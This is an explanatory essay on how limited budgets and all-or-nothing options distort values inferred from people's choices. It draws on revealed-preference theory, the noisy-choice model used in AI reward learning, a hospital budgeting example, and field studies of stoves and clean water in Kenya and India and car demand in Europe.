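# How budget constraints and all-or-nothing options mislead inference of human values from behaviour

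## Inferring values from choices: the basic idea and a running example

Inferring values from choices means working backwards from what people do to what they care about, and how much. A shopper who every week pays two dollars more for one brand of coffee than for a cheaper one presumably values it at least two dollars more. Economists, regulators and designers of AI systems reason the same way, with more data and mathematics.

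Economists study purchases to learn how consumers rank goods and to predict how a tax or subsidy would affect them. Regulators need to know how much the public values safety before they can weigh the benefit of a guard rail against its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Such figures are largely inferred from choices, such as workers' decisions to accept dangerous jobs for extra pay. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives more everyday examples from machine learning, where a person's past choices are used to decide which posts or photos to show them or to predict which jobs they would find rewarding.

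All of these observers could ask people what they value, but they often prefer to watch what people do. Someone who tells a survey that clean air is priceless gives up nothing by saying so, while someone who pays more to live away from a motorway gives up money. In a footnote to *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, the psychologists Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) describe a community's declaration that a value is sacred as an expressed preference, and write that many economists would point out that people's actual choices may contradict it. Behaviour is also plentiful, since shops, hospitals and websites record it without asking anyone anything. But these records usually don't include the reason for a choice, which the person might have given if asked, so the observer has to infer it.

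### Utility, choice sets and revealed preference

Utility is a number that an observer attaches to each option so that options the person wants more get higher numbers. The numbers describe a pattern of choice and have no natural unit, so doubling them all would describe the same behaviour. A choice set is the collection of options that the person could actually have taken. A budget constraint is the limit that money, time or another scarce resource puts on the choice set. Revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is the inference that a person who took one option while another was available prefers the one they took.

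Taken strictly, that inference leaves no room for slips. Someone who takes the train on most mornings and the bus on a few would seem to prefer each to the other. Researchers who work with real data therefore usually assume that better options are chosen more often, though not always. The most common version is the noisy-choice model, which goes back to work by Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce in the late 1950s. Economists and psychologists know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes, and AI researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality. If C is the choice set and r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability of choosing c is

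$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows towards infinity they come closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose that the train is worth 2 to a commuter and the bus 1. With β = 1, the commuter takes the train with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73 per cent. With β = 3, the probability is about 95 per cent. An observer who sees 73 train rides in 100 mornings can run the calculation in reverse. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is roughly 1, so the observer concludes that β times the difference in value is about 1. The observer can infer only this product, and so can't tell whether the commuter mildly prefers the train and chooses carefully (high β) or strongly prefers it and chooses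 carelessly (low β).

The sum in the denominator runs over every option in the choice set, so before estimating anything, the observer must decide what the person could have done. Sometimes this is easy, as when a researcher shows someone two video clips and asks which is better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the model to cases where nobody lays out the options. In these cases, a robot has to learn from whatever a human does in front of it. It tries to learn a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible course of action. The designer treats the human's behaviour as an approximately best choice from a set of options that the designer may have had to assume. This lets the robot learn from many more kinds of behaviour, but what it infers depends on a guess about the alternatives.

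Critics of the noisy-choice model have mostly focused on the chooser's psychology. Evans and colleagues point out that people hold false beliefs, plan badly and change their priorities as a temptation comes closer, and none of these is the random error that β describes. In their experiment, people who saw the same choices as the researchers' model also explained them by systematic errors, so ordinary onlookers already seem to allow for such errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that human motivation does not reduce to preferences or utility functions. These objections are serious, but they leave out another difficulty. Even if someone has simple, fixed values and flawless judgement, their choices can mislead an observer because they also depend on what that person could afford.

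### Robert's hospital

The running example is Robert, a fictional hospital administrator from an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues on what they call taboo trade-offs, meaning exchanges of something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. The researchers gave 228 participants one of eight versions of a story. In half of the versions, Robert can pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other half, he has one liver and two dying boys, a choice the researchers call tragic because he must weigh one life against another. The versions also differed in which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

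Participants rated the decision on scales that the researchers combined into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7. Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the versions with two boys, it stayed close to 3.8 whichever child he saved. In the versions involving money, outrage was higher when Robert thought for a long time. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after much deliberation. Participants also said whether Robert should lose his job and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision. They were judging Robert as much as his decision, and inferring his values from what he chose and how long he took to choose it.

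The participants did not know how many lives the better equipment would save, though it would presumably save some. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied numbers in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why anyone should describe good decisions in terms of utility. In his version, Robert has a budget of $100 million and a long list of things to spend it on. Yudkowsky gives three of them, and dividing each one's price by the number of lives it saves gives the cost per life.

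| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene when they insert central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A new dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,300 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky then assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally, and does not care about money "even a tiny bit". Real administrators are not like this, but the assumption makes the example useful. Because we know Robert's values in advance, we can check an observer's inferences against them, which we cannot do with a real person.

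Now suppose that Robert does his job perfectly, saving as many lives as his budget allows. If he funded something at $900,000 per life while refusing something at $300,000 per life, he could save more by moving $900,000 from the first to the second, which would lose one life and save three. So everything he funded must cost no more per life than anything he refused, at least where he can buy the options in small enough pieces, and a cut-off price lies somewhere between the two groups. An observer going through the accounts might find that Robert took every option that saved more than one life per $500,000 and refused every option that saved fewer. He bought the dialysis machine and trained the nurses, but did not buy Johnny's liver. A person who thinks a life is worth $500,000 would make the same choices.

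Yudkowsky is careful to say only that Robert's choices "look like" they follow a price per life. The argument does not show that Robert has any such figure in mind. He may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant and rearrange his purchases until he can find no way to save anyone else. His choices may also fit a range of prices. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, with nothing on the list in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. The three options in the table alone would fit any price between about $33,300 and $1,000,000, and the rest of the list narrows that range.

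Describing what Robert wants is harder for the observer. An obvious candidate is a rule that scores each option by the lives it saves, minus its cost divided by $500,000, and predicts that he will buy whatever scores above zero. The nurse training scores 99.98, the dialysis machine 2.8, and Johnny's liver minus 1, so the rule fits all of these decisions. But it describes his values wrongly, because it treats $500,000 as worth as much to him as a human life, when by assumption he does not want to keep any money. More records from the same year, under the same budget, would not expose the error.

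An observer can still learn something true about Robert from his choices. Yudkowsky also considers a version of him who values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. This Robert will move $100,000 from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children, because he values two children as much as ten old people. If he elsewhere made two trades that each gave up one child to save two old people, he would end up saving four old people instead of the original eight, with nothing gained in return. To avoid such waste, an administrator must weigh children against old people at a consistent rate, which an observer can estimate from enough of his decisions. This rate compares two things Robert cares about, whereas the $500,000 compares lives with money, which he does not care about.

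Yudkowsky's Robert turned Johnny down because of the opportunity cost, the lives that the money could have saved if he had spent it elsewhere. The $500,000 figure therefore doesn't show that Robert puts money above a child's life, which is how the experiment's participants judged an administrator who leaves Johnny without a liver. The figure is still meaningful, because it came from Robert's real decisions and predicts similar ones.

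Three features of his position can make such a figure misrepresent his values. His budget is limited, so his cut-off depends partly on how much money he has. The link is what economists call the shadow price of the budget, which is how much more of what he wants one extra dollar would bring. Many of his options are indivisible, so he may turn down an excellent one because he cannot pay for all of it, and he will then seem indifferent to the people it would have saved. He may also hold money back for patients who have not yet arrived, so an observer who sees only the unspent balance could conclude that he would rather keep money than save lives.

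## How a limited budget changes the value that choices appear to show

Robert's cut-off of $500,000 per life comes from a budgeting problem, and working through that problem shows what the figure depends on.

### The shadow price of Robert's budget

Number the options on Robert's list from 1 to n. Option i costs cᵢ dollars and has a value of vᵢ to him, which in his case is the number of lives it saves. He buys a share xᵢ of it, anywhere from nothing (0) to all of it (1). Nobody can really buy a third of a dialysis machine, but allowing fractions keeps the mathematics simple. With a budget of B dollars, Robert's problem is to

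$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i \le B, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1$$

A method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange replaces the spending limit with a notional charge of λ on every dollar, at whatever level makes Robert's spending come to B. He then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i - \lambda\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i - B\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i + \lambda B$$

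Each option has its own term on the right-hand side, so Robert can consider the options one at a time. Buying more of option i raises the total if vᵢ is greater than λcᵢ and lowers it if vᵢ is smaller. He therefore buys all of any option whose value per dollar, vᵢ/cᵢ, is above λ, and none of any option below it. He spends any remaining money on options whose value per dollar is exactly λ.

The charge λ is the shadow price of the budget. If V(B) is the largest number of lives that Robert can save with B dollars, then λ is the slope of V, and his cut-off is 1/λ dollars per life. When the cut-off is $500,000 per life, λ is 0.000002, so another million dollars would save two more people.

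The $500,000 figure does not depend on how strongly Robert cares about his patients. If he cared twice as much about every life, every vᵢ would double, and so would λ. He would buy the same things, and an observer would infer the same figure.

The size of the budget, on the other hand, matters a great deal. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* leaves most of Robert's list open, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the list offers $40 million of programmes that save a life for every $100,000, $80 million of programmes at $500,000 per life, and $100 million of transplants at $1,000,000 per life, the price of Johnny's liver. (The nurse training and the dialysis machine cost too little to affect the totals.)

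| Budget | What Robert buys | Lives saved | Cut-off per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Three-quarters of the $100,000 programmes | 300 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | All of the $100,000 programmes and $60 million of the $500,000 ones | 520 | $500,000 |
| $150 million | All of both, and $30 million of transplants | 590 | $1,000,000 |
| $250 million | Everything, with $30 million to spare | 660 | None |

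Robert has the same values in every row, yet the price he seems to put on a life rises tenfold between the first row and the third. In the last row λ is zero because he has nothing left to buy, and an observer could conclude that he would pay any price. The available options also affect his apparent price per life. Suppose Robert has $100 million and somebody offers him a new $70 million vaccination programme that saves a life for every $50,000. He takes it and spends his other $30 million on the $100,000 programmes. His apparent price per life falls from $500,000 to $100,000, while the number of people he saves that year rises from 520 to 1,700.

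Ruth, another administrator, does put a price on a life. She would pay up to $600,000 to save one, and beyond that she would rather keep the money. With $100 million, she buys exactly what Robert buys. With $150 million, she spends $120 million and keeps the rest, while Robert spends the remaining $30 million on transplants and saves thirty more people. If $500,000 were Robert's true price for a life, he too would have kept some of the larger budget. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by comparing accounts from years with different budgets, as long as the hospital lets its administrators keep unspent money and Robert is not saving it for future patients. Until Robert's budget changes, an observer can conclude only that he would pay at least $500,000 to save a life.

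### Willingness to pay and the marginal utility of money

Most people are less single-minded than Robert. They care about money because they have many other uses for it, and a purchase shows how they weigh one thing against all the rest. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something. Let u(c) be the utility of having c dollars to spend on everything else, and let v be the utility that some good would add. For a person with income y, WTP is the amount W that would leave them no better or worse off:

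$$u(y - W) + v = u(y)$$

If W is small compared with income, giving it up costs the person about W times u′(y), where u′(y) is the marginal utility of money, or the extra utility from one more dollar of spending. Setting that cost equal to v gives

$$W \approx \frac{v}{u'(y)}$$

A person's willingness to pay (WTP) for a good is its value to them divided by the marginal utility of money, which is the shadow price of their budget. An observer who sees only WTP can't tell whether someone pays little because they don't value the good much or because each dollar matters a lot to them. The commuter's train and bus rides were ambiguous in a similar way.

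Economists often assume that u(c) is the natural logarithm of c. The marginal utility of money is then 1/c, so a dollar matters fifty times as much to someone living on $1,000 as to someone living on $50,000. The equation for W now has an exact solution:

$$W = y\,(1 - e^{-v})$$

There is a matching formula for willingness to accept (WTA), the least money a person would take to go without something. If the person already has the good, WTA is the payment A that makes up for losing it, so u(y + A) = u(y) + v. With logarithmic utility,

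$$A = y\,(e^{v} - 1)$$

| Value of the good (v) | Income | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $95 | $105 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 | $4,758 | $5,259 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $865 | $6,389 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $43,233 | $319,453 |

In the first two rows, the good adds the same utility to both lives, but the richer person will pay fifty times as much for it. An observer who treated willingness to pay as a direct measure of value would conclude that the poorer person hardly wants it. The same effect explains much of the difference in how much rich and poor people appear to value their own safety.

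An observer could try to correct for income by multiplying each WTP by the person's marginal utility of money, but would first have to know how fast marginal utility falls as spending rises. If it fell with the square of spending, the richer person would pay about 2,500 times as much for a small benefit of equal value. The correction also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for two different people, which purchases alone cannot establish. Comparing one person's choices is safer because the marginal utility of money cancels out. If someone would pay $10 for one small thing and $20 for another, the second is worth about twice as much to them.

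For large benefits even this comparison fails, because nobody can pay more than they have. At an income of $1,000, a good with v = 2 has a WTP of $865, and doubling its value to v = 4 raises WTP only to $982. WTA has no such ceiling. It reaches $6,389 in the third row, while WTP stays below $1,000. For the small benefit in the first row, the two are only $10 apart. Someone who would refuse $6,000 to give up a medical treatment, but could not have raised $900 to buy it, therefore has consistent preferences.

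### Lending households the money for a stove

These formulas treat income as a single sum that a person can spend at any time. A real household earns and spends week by week, and if it can't borrow, it may have to pass up a purchase that would pay for itself within months. In *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, Berkouwer and Dean (2022) lent some people the money to measure how much being unable to borrow lowers WTP.

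Researchers enrolled 1,018 households in low-income settlements in Nairobi that cooked mainly on traditional charcoal stoves. The median household earned $35 a week. The researchers offered them a better-insulated stove that shops sold for $40. It burns the same charcoal and cooks the same way, but it cut charcoal spending by 39 per cent, saving $237 over its two-year warranty.

To find each household's willingness to pay (WTP), the researchers sealed a randomly chosen price in an envelope before visiting. A field officer asked whether the respondent would buy the stove at $20, then raised or lowered the price until the respondent settled on a maximum. They then opened the envelope. If the price inside was no higher than the maximum, the respondent bought the stove at that price, and otherwise the respondent could not buy it. Since the stated maximum had no effect on the price, nobody could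 gain by understating it. The random prices also meant that chance decided which of two households with the same WTP got a stove, so the researchers could measure what the stove saved by comparing such households.

Average WTP without a loan was $12. Taken at face value, this suggests that the households put very little weight on the future or did not believe in the savings. Berkouwer and Dean's equation for WTP, which they write as p*, allows for another explanation:

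$$u(c_0) - u(c_0 - p^* + l) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(t)\,\big[u(c_t + \psi_t - r_t) - u(c_t)\big]$$

Here c₀ is what the household would otherwise spend today and cₜ what it would spend in a later period t. The loan is l, the repayments are rₜ, the fuel savings are ψₜ, and D(t) is the weight the household puts on the future. The left side is what the household gives up today, and the right side is what it gains later. Without a loan, and for small amounts, the equation simplifies to

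$$p^* \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(t)\,\frac{u'(c_t)}{u'(c_0)}\,\psi_t$$

Each dollar of future savings counts in proportion to how much a dollar will matter then compared with now. So a family that is patient and fully believes the savings will come will still offer little for them if money is especially tight today.

To test this, the researchers let a random group pay for the stove over three months at 1.16 per cent interest a month. They had told all the households about the offer a month in advance, to give those without the loan time to set cash aside. The loan raised WTP by $12.54, to about $25, which is roughly what the stove would save during those three months. Households could not use savings that came after the last repayment to pay off the loan, and WTP stayed far below $237.

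The researchers tested whether the households had not thought about the savings. They texted some households every three days to ask what they had spent on charcoal. Before naming a price, these respondents wrote down their expected savings for each week of the coming year and took five minutes to think them over. This had no detectable effect on willingness to pay, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than $1.70.

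However, some of the loan's effect had little to do with the budget. The loan raised WTP by about $4 less among respondents who saw their future repayments on a screen while naming a price. About a third of the effect seems to come from people overlooking later costs. Others may have named high prices because they did not intend to repay. Borrowers repaid 72 per cent on average, and the only penalty for default was losing the stove. Even when Berkouwer and Dean treated every default as deliberate, the loan raised WTP by $4.52. Tight budgets do hold down what these households offer, but the full $12.54 effect probably overstates how much three months of credit eases those budgets.

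Most households had more than $12, since the median one had $30 in savings. But they had other pressing uses for that money, and some may have been keeping their ability to borrow for emergencies. When the researchers asked 153 people in a pilot study why they had not bought the stove, they overwhelmingly cited affordability, and nobody said that the stove would spoil the food or break. Berkouwer and Dean found that 83 per cent of buyers still had an improved stove in use three and a half years later.

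WTP was also a poor guide to which households had most to gain, since it was unrelated to how much a household expected to save or actually saved, even among those with a loan. Berkouwer and Dean suggest that people judged the average savings fairly well but were unsure of their own. They warn against using WTP to measure benefits in settings like this one, because it reflects both how much people want something and how much they can pay.

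Their second trial suggests that credit is only part of the explanation. It ran from August to December 2025 in Nakuru County, Kenya, with 2,134 households that cooked with charcoal. The stove was an electric induction model priced at $82, and *Subsidise the stove, not the electricity* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2026) puts its lifetime energy savings at about $184. According to *Green subsidies with demand distortions* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2026), households would pay only 11 per cent of the discounted value of the savings, or 19 per cent with an interest-free loan.

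The remaining gap might mean that the loan relieved only part of the cash shortage, or that something else was also holding WTP down. To look for other causes, the researchers subsidised the stove's electricity by up to 75 per cent. Each dollar of subsidy raised WTP by one cent, which they take as a sign that households were short-sighted or gave little thought to running costs. But households that pay 11 cents for a dollar of fuel savings might be expected to pay about 11 cents for a dollar of cheaper electricity, and the trial could rule out only effects above 16 cents. It is harder to explain by the purchase price why households that already owned the stove barely used it more when electricity was cheaper. They may have been inattentive, or they may already have been cooking as much as they wanted.

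### Buying clean water and refusing money for it

People don't need cash to turn down money, so measuring willingness to accept (WTA) instead of willingness to pay (WTP) avoids some of the limits on what people can pay. In *The Value of Clean Water*, Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan (2026) measured both in rural Odisha, one of India's poorest states. Their experiment covered about 60,000 households in 120 villages, but the company delivering the water had financial problems and could take part in only 99 villages. The company treats water in the village and delivers it to homes in sealed bottles, for 1.4 rupees a litre in most villages.

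In some villages, the researchers gave randomly chosen households discounts of 10, 50 or 90 per cent. In others, they gave households up to 400 litres a month for free. In a third set, households were offered the same free 400 litres but could take a rebate of between 10 and 100 per cent of the normal price for each bottle they did not order. A household with a 10 per cent discount therefore faced the same trade-off between water and money as one with a 90 per cent rebate, but the first had to pay for the water while the second had to turn down a payment.

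Only about 1 per cent of households without any offer bought water in a given month. But among households that could take the full price in cash instead, more than 90 per cent still ordered water. From purchases at the various discounts, the researchers estimated an average willingness to pay of 132 rupees a month (about $20 a year). At the highest rebate, households ordered about 300 litres a month and gave up 420 rupees (about $60 a year). Their willingness to accept must be at least that high, because even this rebate did not persuade most of them to give up the water.

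Could the budget's ceiling on WTP explain the gap? The logarithmic formulas give a rough answer. Combining them to remove v gives

$$A = \frac{yW}{y - W}$$

Median household spending was about 9,000 rupees a month. With that as y and 132 rupees as W, the formula predicts a WTA of 134 rupees, far below 420. Clean water takes up too little of the budget for the ceiling to matter much. Burlig and colleagues also think changes in income are unlikely to explain the difference.

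A general shortage of money makes each dollar matter more, so a household will pay fewer dollars for water but will also accept fewer dollars to go without it. It therefore doesn't create a gap by itself, and it may make even the $60 an underestimate of how much the water matters to these families. A shortage of cash on a particular day can create a gap, because it makes buying harder without making a rebate easier to accept. The median household said it could spend no more than 500 rupees the next day without borrowing, and 300 litres at full price would cost 420 rupees. Most customers could pay at the end of the month, which eased the problem but may not have removed it.

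Burlig and colleagues favour an explanation based on substitutes. In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann showed that WTA can far exceed WTP when money cannot buy a good replacement for what is given up. A household that gives up its clean water can spend the rebate on food or phone credit, but neither makes the well water safe. The best-known bottled brand costs more than three times as much, and few households treat their water with chlorine, although shops sell it cheaply. This explanation fits the setting, but the experiment did not vary which substitutes were available, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

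People also tend to ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. The researchers doubt that this attachment matters much here, because the households with rebates had no bottles to hand back and had to place an order like everyone else. But people can also become attached to an entitlement. The researchers acknowledge that households may have seen the offer as money meant for water and felt they ought to use it that way.

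Whether a government should use WTP or WTA depends partly on what people are entitled to. WTP assumes that a household has no claim to clean water and must buy it, while WTA assumes that the water already belongs to the household. Burlig and colleagues argue that WTA is the right measure in India, where the constitution guarantees access to clean water.

### Ten days' walking or 89 cents

Earlier research had suggested that poor households put a low value on clean water. For *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Kremer, Leino and colleagues followed 184 springs in western Kenya while a charity sealed them in concrete, in random order, to keep out dirt. Sealing a spring reduced diarrhoea among young children by about a quarter. Households did not pay for the water, but many could choose between a cleaner spring and a closer source, so the researchers could see how much further they would walk for cleaner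 water.

The researchers analysed these trips with a version of the noisy-choice model in which the value of a source depended on its distance and whether the charity had sealed it. Dividing the weight on sealing by the weight on a minute's walk cancels out β and gives the value of a sealed spring in minutes of walking. The average household valued a sealed spring at 32.4 eight-hour days of walking a year.

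To convert days of walking into dollars, the researchers had to estimate the value of people's time. They asked 104 respondents how much further they would walk to a sealed spring and how much they would pay for one, then divided the money by the time. This valued a day at about 9 cents, 7 per cent of the local farm wage, and a year's access to a sealed spring at $2.96. At the full farm wage of $1.26 a day, the same walking would have been valued at about $41. Burlig and colleagues update the $2.96 to $4.44 in 2023 dollars, less than a quarter of the willingness to pay they found in Odisha.

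The full wage is probably too high a value for people's time, since farm work is seasonal and often far away. But the 9 cents depends on how much cash people have as well as how they value their spare time, because it is based on what they said they would pay. People with little cash may offer very little money for something they would gladly walk to get. Their time then appears less valuable than it is, which lowers the dollar value assigned to every walk they choose to make.

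Burlig and colleagues put more weight on another difference. They argue that earlier studies measured clean water together with its drawbacks, such as walking to fetch it or the taste of chlorine. Free distribution helps separate these drawbacks from the budget, because a household needs no money to accept something free. Many households do not use chlorine even when it is free, so its price cannot be the main obstacle. About 90 per cent of the Odisha households took the delivered water when it was free, and very few bought it at full price, so price clearly mattered there. The comparison with Kenya is less clear-cut because home delivery also saved the Odisha households time, which probably raised their WTP. Families in Kenya also got a smaller improvement, since they often contaminated the spring water again on the way home or in storage.

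Kremer and colleagues also estimated from their figures that parents would pay at most $769 to prevent one child's death, and took this as a sign that demand for health rises steeply with income. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, used a higher value of time in its summary of the study, *Cleaning Springs in Kenya*, and arrived at $2,715. It concluded that either parents did not understand the link between clean water and diarrhoea, or they valued their children's health less than researchers usually assume.

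Parents might instead understand the link and care a great deal about their children, but have very little money. J-PAL also reports that households would give up at most 10.1 working days, or 89 cents, to prevent one case of diarrhoea. When paid work is scarce, spending those days walking is not the same sacrifice as losing ten days' wages. Still, ten days is a long time to walk to spare a child one illness, and it looks like indifference only when each day is valued at 9 cents.

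## When options people could not take are counted as options they refused

The Kenyan households in the spring study could all walk to the sources they were choosing between, and the difficulty was putting a price on the walk. Observers face a different problem when they count options the person could never have taken. A shop's sales records look the same whether a family turned down a $40 stove or could not raise the money for it.

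The noisy-choice model shows how this misleads an observer. Suppose every commuter values a taxi 1 more than the bus, even after accounting for the fare. With β = 1, a commuter who can choose takes the taxi on 73 per cent of mornings. But half of the commuters don't have the money for the fare and always take the bus, so the observer counts taxis on only about 36.6 per cent of all mornings. Assuming that everyone could have taken a taxi, the observer estimates its value relative to the bus as ln(36.6/63.4), or about −0.55, and wrongly concludes that commuters value the bus more. Observing more mornings would only make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

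An observer who studies one commuter at a time can limit the error by estimating a separate value for each option. In the noisy-choice formula, the odds between two options don't depend on the other options, so wrongly assuming that the commuter could take a taxi wouldn't distort the estimate of how much they prefer the train to the bus. But researchers often want to predict choices among options that nobody has tried, so they score options by features such as price, speed and comfort. A commuter who never takes the taxi then appears to hate spending money or to care little for comfort, and the observer applies that conclusion to trains and cars.

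### A product that half the customers cannot afford

Economists call this error omitted budget constraint bias. Pesendorfer, Schiraldi and Silva-Junior (2023), in *Omitted budget constraint bias in discrete-choice demand models*, work through two small examples in which the true values are known. Consumers can buy one unit of a product or none. Buying it gives a consumer with income y a utility of ε − αp/y, where p is the price and ε is how much that consumer likes the product, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. Not buying gives zero. The number α is the consumers' price sensitivity, and dividing it by income makes each dollar matter more to poorer people. The probability that a consumer buys is then

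$$P(\text{buy} \mid y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\alpha p}{10y} & \text{if } p \le y \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } p > y \end{cases}$$

In the first example, α is 4 and the price is 5. Half of the consumers have an income of 4, so they cannot pay the price. The other half have an income of 10, and each buys with probability 1 − (4 × 5)/(10 × 10), or 80 per cent, so 40 per cent of all consumers buy.

A researcher who sees the 40 per cent, knows the incomes and forgets the budget constraint will apply the upper line of the formula to everyone. To find α, the researcher solves

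$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{5\alpha}{100}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{5\alpha}{40}\right) = 0.4$$

The answer is about 6.86, which Pesendorfer and colleagues give as 6.8. The researcher needed a high price sensitivity to explain why so few of the poorer consumers bought. Even then, the fitted model predicts that 14 per cent of them buy something they can't afford, and it offsets these impossible sales by predicting that fewer of the richer consumers buy than actually do.

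| | Truth | Fitted without the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Price sensitivity (α) | 4 | 6.8 |
| Richer consumers who buy at a price of 5 | 80% | 66% |
| Poorer consumers who buy at a price of 5 | 0% | 14% |
| All consumers who buy at a price of 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Elasticity at a price of 5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| All consumers who buy at a price of 6 | 38% | 29% |
| All consumers who buy at a price of 4 | 72% | 52% |

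Elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price goes up by 1 per cent. The researcher expects a small price rise to reduce sales by six times as much as it really would. The last two rows, calculated from the same formulas, show that the fitted model underestimates the effect of a price cut from 5 to 4. This cut lets the poorer half buy, and sales nearly double. The researcher expects a much smaller increase because he or she thinks these people could have bought all along.

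In the second example, incomes are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and α is still 4. At a price of 6, about 30 per cent of consumers buy. The researcher again overestimates price sensitivity, at 5.9, but this time underestimates how strongly sales respond to price, with a fitted elasticity of −1.33 compared with the true value of −1.74.

The elasticity error changes direction because a price rise loses both customers who decide the product is no longer worth the money and customers who can no longer pay. In the first example, nobody has an income just above 5, so a small rise prices nobody out. In the second, some people have incomes just above 6, and by Pesendorfer and colleagues' formula they account for about three-quarters of the sales lost to a small rise. The model without a budget leaves these people out. An observer who ignores the budget therefore overestimates people's reluctance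 to spend in both examples, but the error in predicted sales depends on how many people have incomes close to the price.

### Cars in Belgium, France and Germany

Budgets were part of the theory from early on. In 1981 the economist Daniel McFadden described consumers as choosing among the products they could afford. Later researchers often dropped that condition, partly because of a mathematical shortcut. In a common model of car buying, a person with income y who buys a car at price p has y − p left for everything else, and spending that money gives a utility of α log(y − p). Buying the car therefore changes this part of utility by

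$$\alpha \log\left(1 - \frac{p}{y}\right) \approx -\frac{\alpha p}{y}$$

The approximation on the right is easier to work with and is accurate for cheap goods. When the price is a tenth of income, the exact figure is −0.105α and the approximate one is −0.1α. For a car that costs twice the buyer's income, the expression on the left is undefined, because the buyer would have a negative amount left to spend. The expression on the right gives −2α, which treats the car as affordable but unattractive. Researchers who use the approximation can therefore include cars among the options of buyers who could not afford them without getting an error message.

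To measure how much this matters, Pesendorfer and colleagues fitted the model twice to sales of new cars in the three countries from 1990 to 1999. In one version, households could buy only cars that cost no more than their annual disposable income. In the other, every household could buy any car. Under the income limit, a household at the fifth percentile of income in 1990 could buy about half of the car models, and one at the 25th percentile could buy most of them.

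Leaving out the budget raised the estimated price sensitivity in all three countries by 11 to 24 per cent, depending on the country and on the share of potential buyers the researchers assumed had bought nothing. Their introduction gives a range of 11 to 78 per cent, but no estimate in their tables of car results supports the higher figure. One of their simulations does show an error of 78 per cent, but in elasticity.

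These estimates are imprecise. Most have standard errors above 1, while the gap between the two versions is only 0.5 to 0.9. But both versions use the same sales figures, so they share much of the uncertainty, and the gap has the same sign in all six comparisons. The annual-income rule is also crude. Some buyers can borrow or use savings to buy more expensive cars, while hardly anyone can spend a whole year's income on a car. Pesendorfer and colleagues think the rule probably understates the problem, since poorer households often struggle to get car loans and can spend only a small part of their income on transport.

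Omitting the budget also raised the estimated elasticities for most cars, by an average of 24 to 29 per cent for the most expensive models and 13 to 18 per cent for the others. It made price rises look less harmful too. Pesendorfer and colleagues calculated how much money would compensate car buyers for a 10 per cent increase in all prices. In Germany, the model without a budget underestimated this amount by $142 on average, out of roughly $1,650. A likely reason is that when a model exaggerates how much each dollar matters to people, it converts any given loss into fewer dollars.

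Estimates of other preferences can be wrong too. In the simulations, better products cost more, the true price sensitivity was 4, and the true weight on quality was 3. With two products on sale, the model without a budget estimated price sensitivity at about 4.2. With eight, it estimated price sensitivity at between 6.3 and 6.6 and the weight on quality at about 2.4. The estimated weight on quality was too low because some people could not afford the better products, and the model attributed their choices to caring less about quality.

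Pesendorfer and colleagues suggest that the same error may lie behind an older result. In 1995 Pinelopi Goldberg found that low-income consumers disliked high car prices more strongly than high-income consumers. If low-income consumers could not afford some cars, removing those cars from their choice sets might shrink the difference. This is plausible, but Pesendorfer and colleagues did not re-estimate Goldberg's model. Some difference would probably remain, since poorer people usually have a higher marginal utility of money. That and ignoring their budgets both make them look more sensitive to price, so we cannot tell from Goldberg's finding alone how much each contributes.

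A short budget period can make cheap goods unaffordable, as well as expensive ones like cars. Pesendorfer and colleagues cite research by Eugenio Miravete and Katja Seim, who found that people buy more alcohol just after payday.

### Surveys that imply implausibly high prices

To price a new product, companies often use conjoint analysis, a survey that shows people several made-up products with different features and prices and asks which they would choose. Market researchers have long known that the resulting prices can be unrealistically high. They usually respond by making the choices more realistic or discarding respondents who seem to be answering at random. Pachali, Kurz and Otter (2020), in *Omitted Budget Constraint Bias in Single-Unit Demand Models*, argue instead that the prices can be too high because the standard analysis leaves out respondents' budgets.

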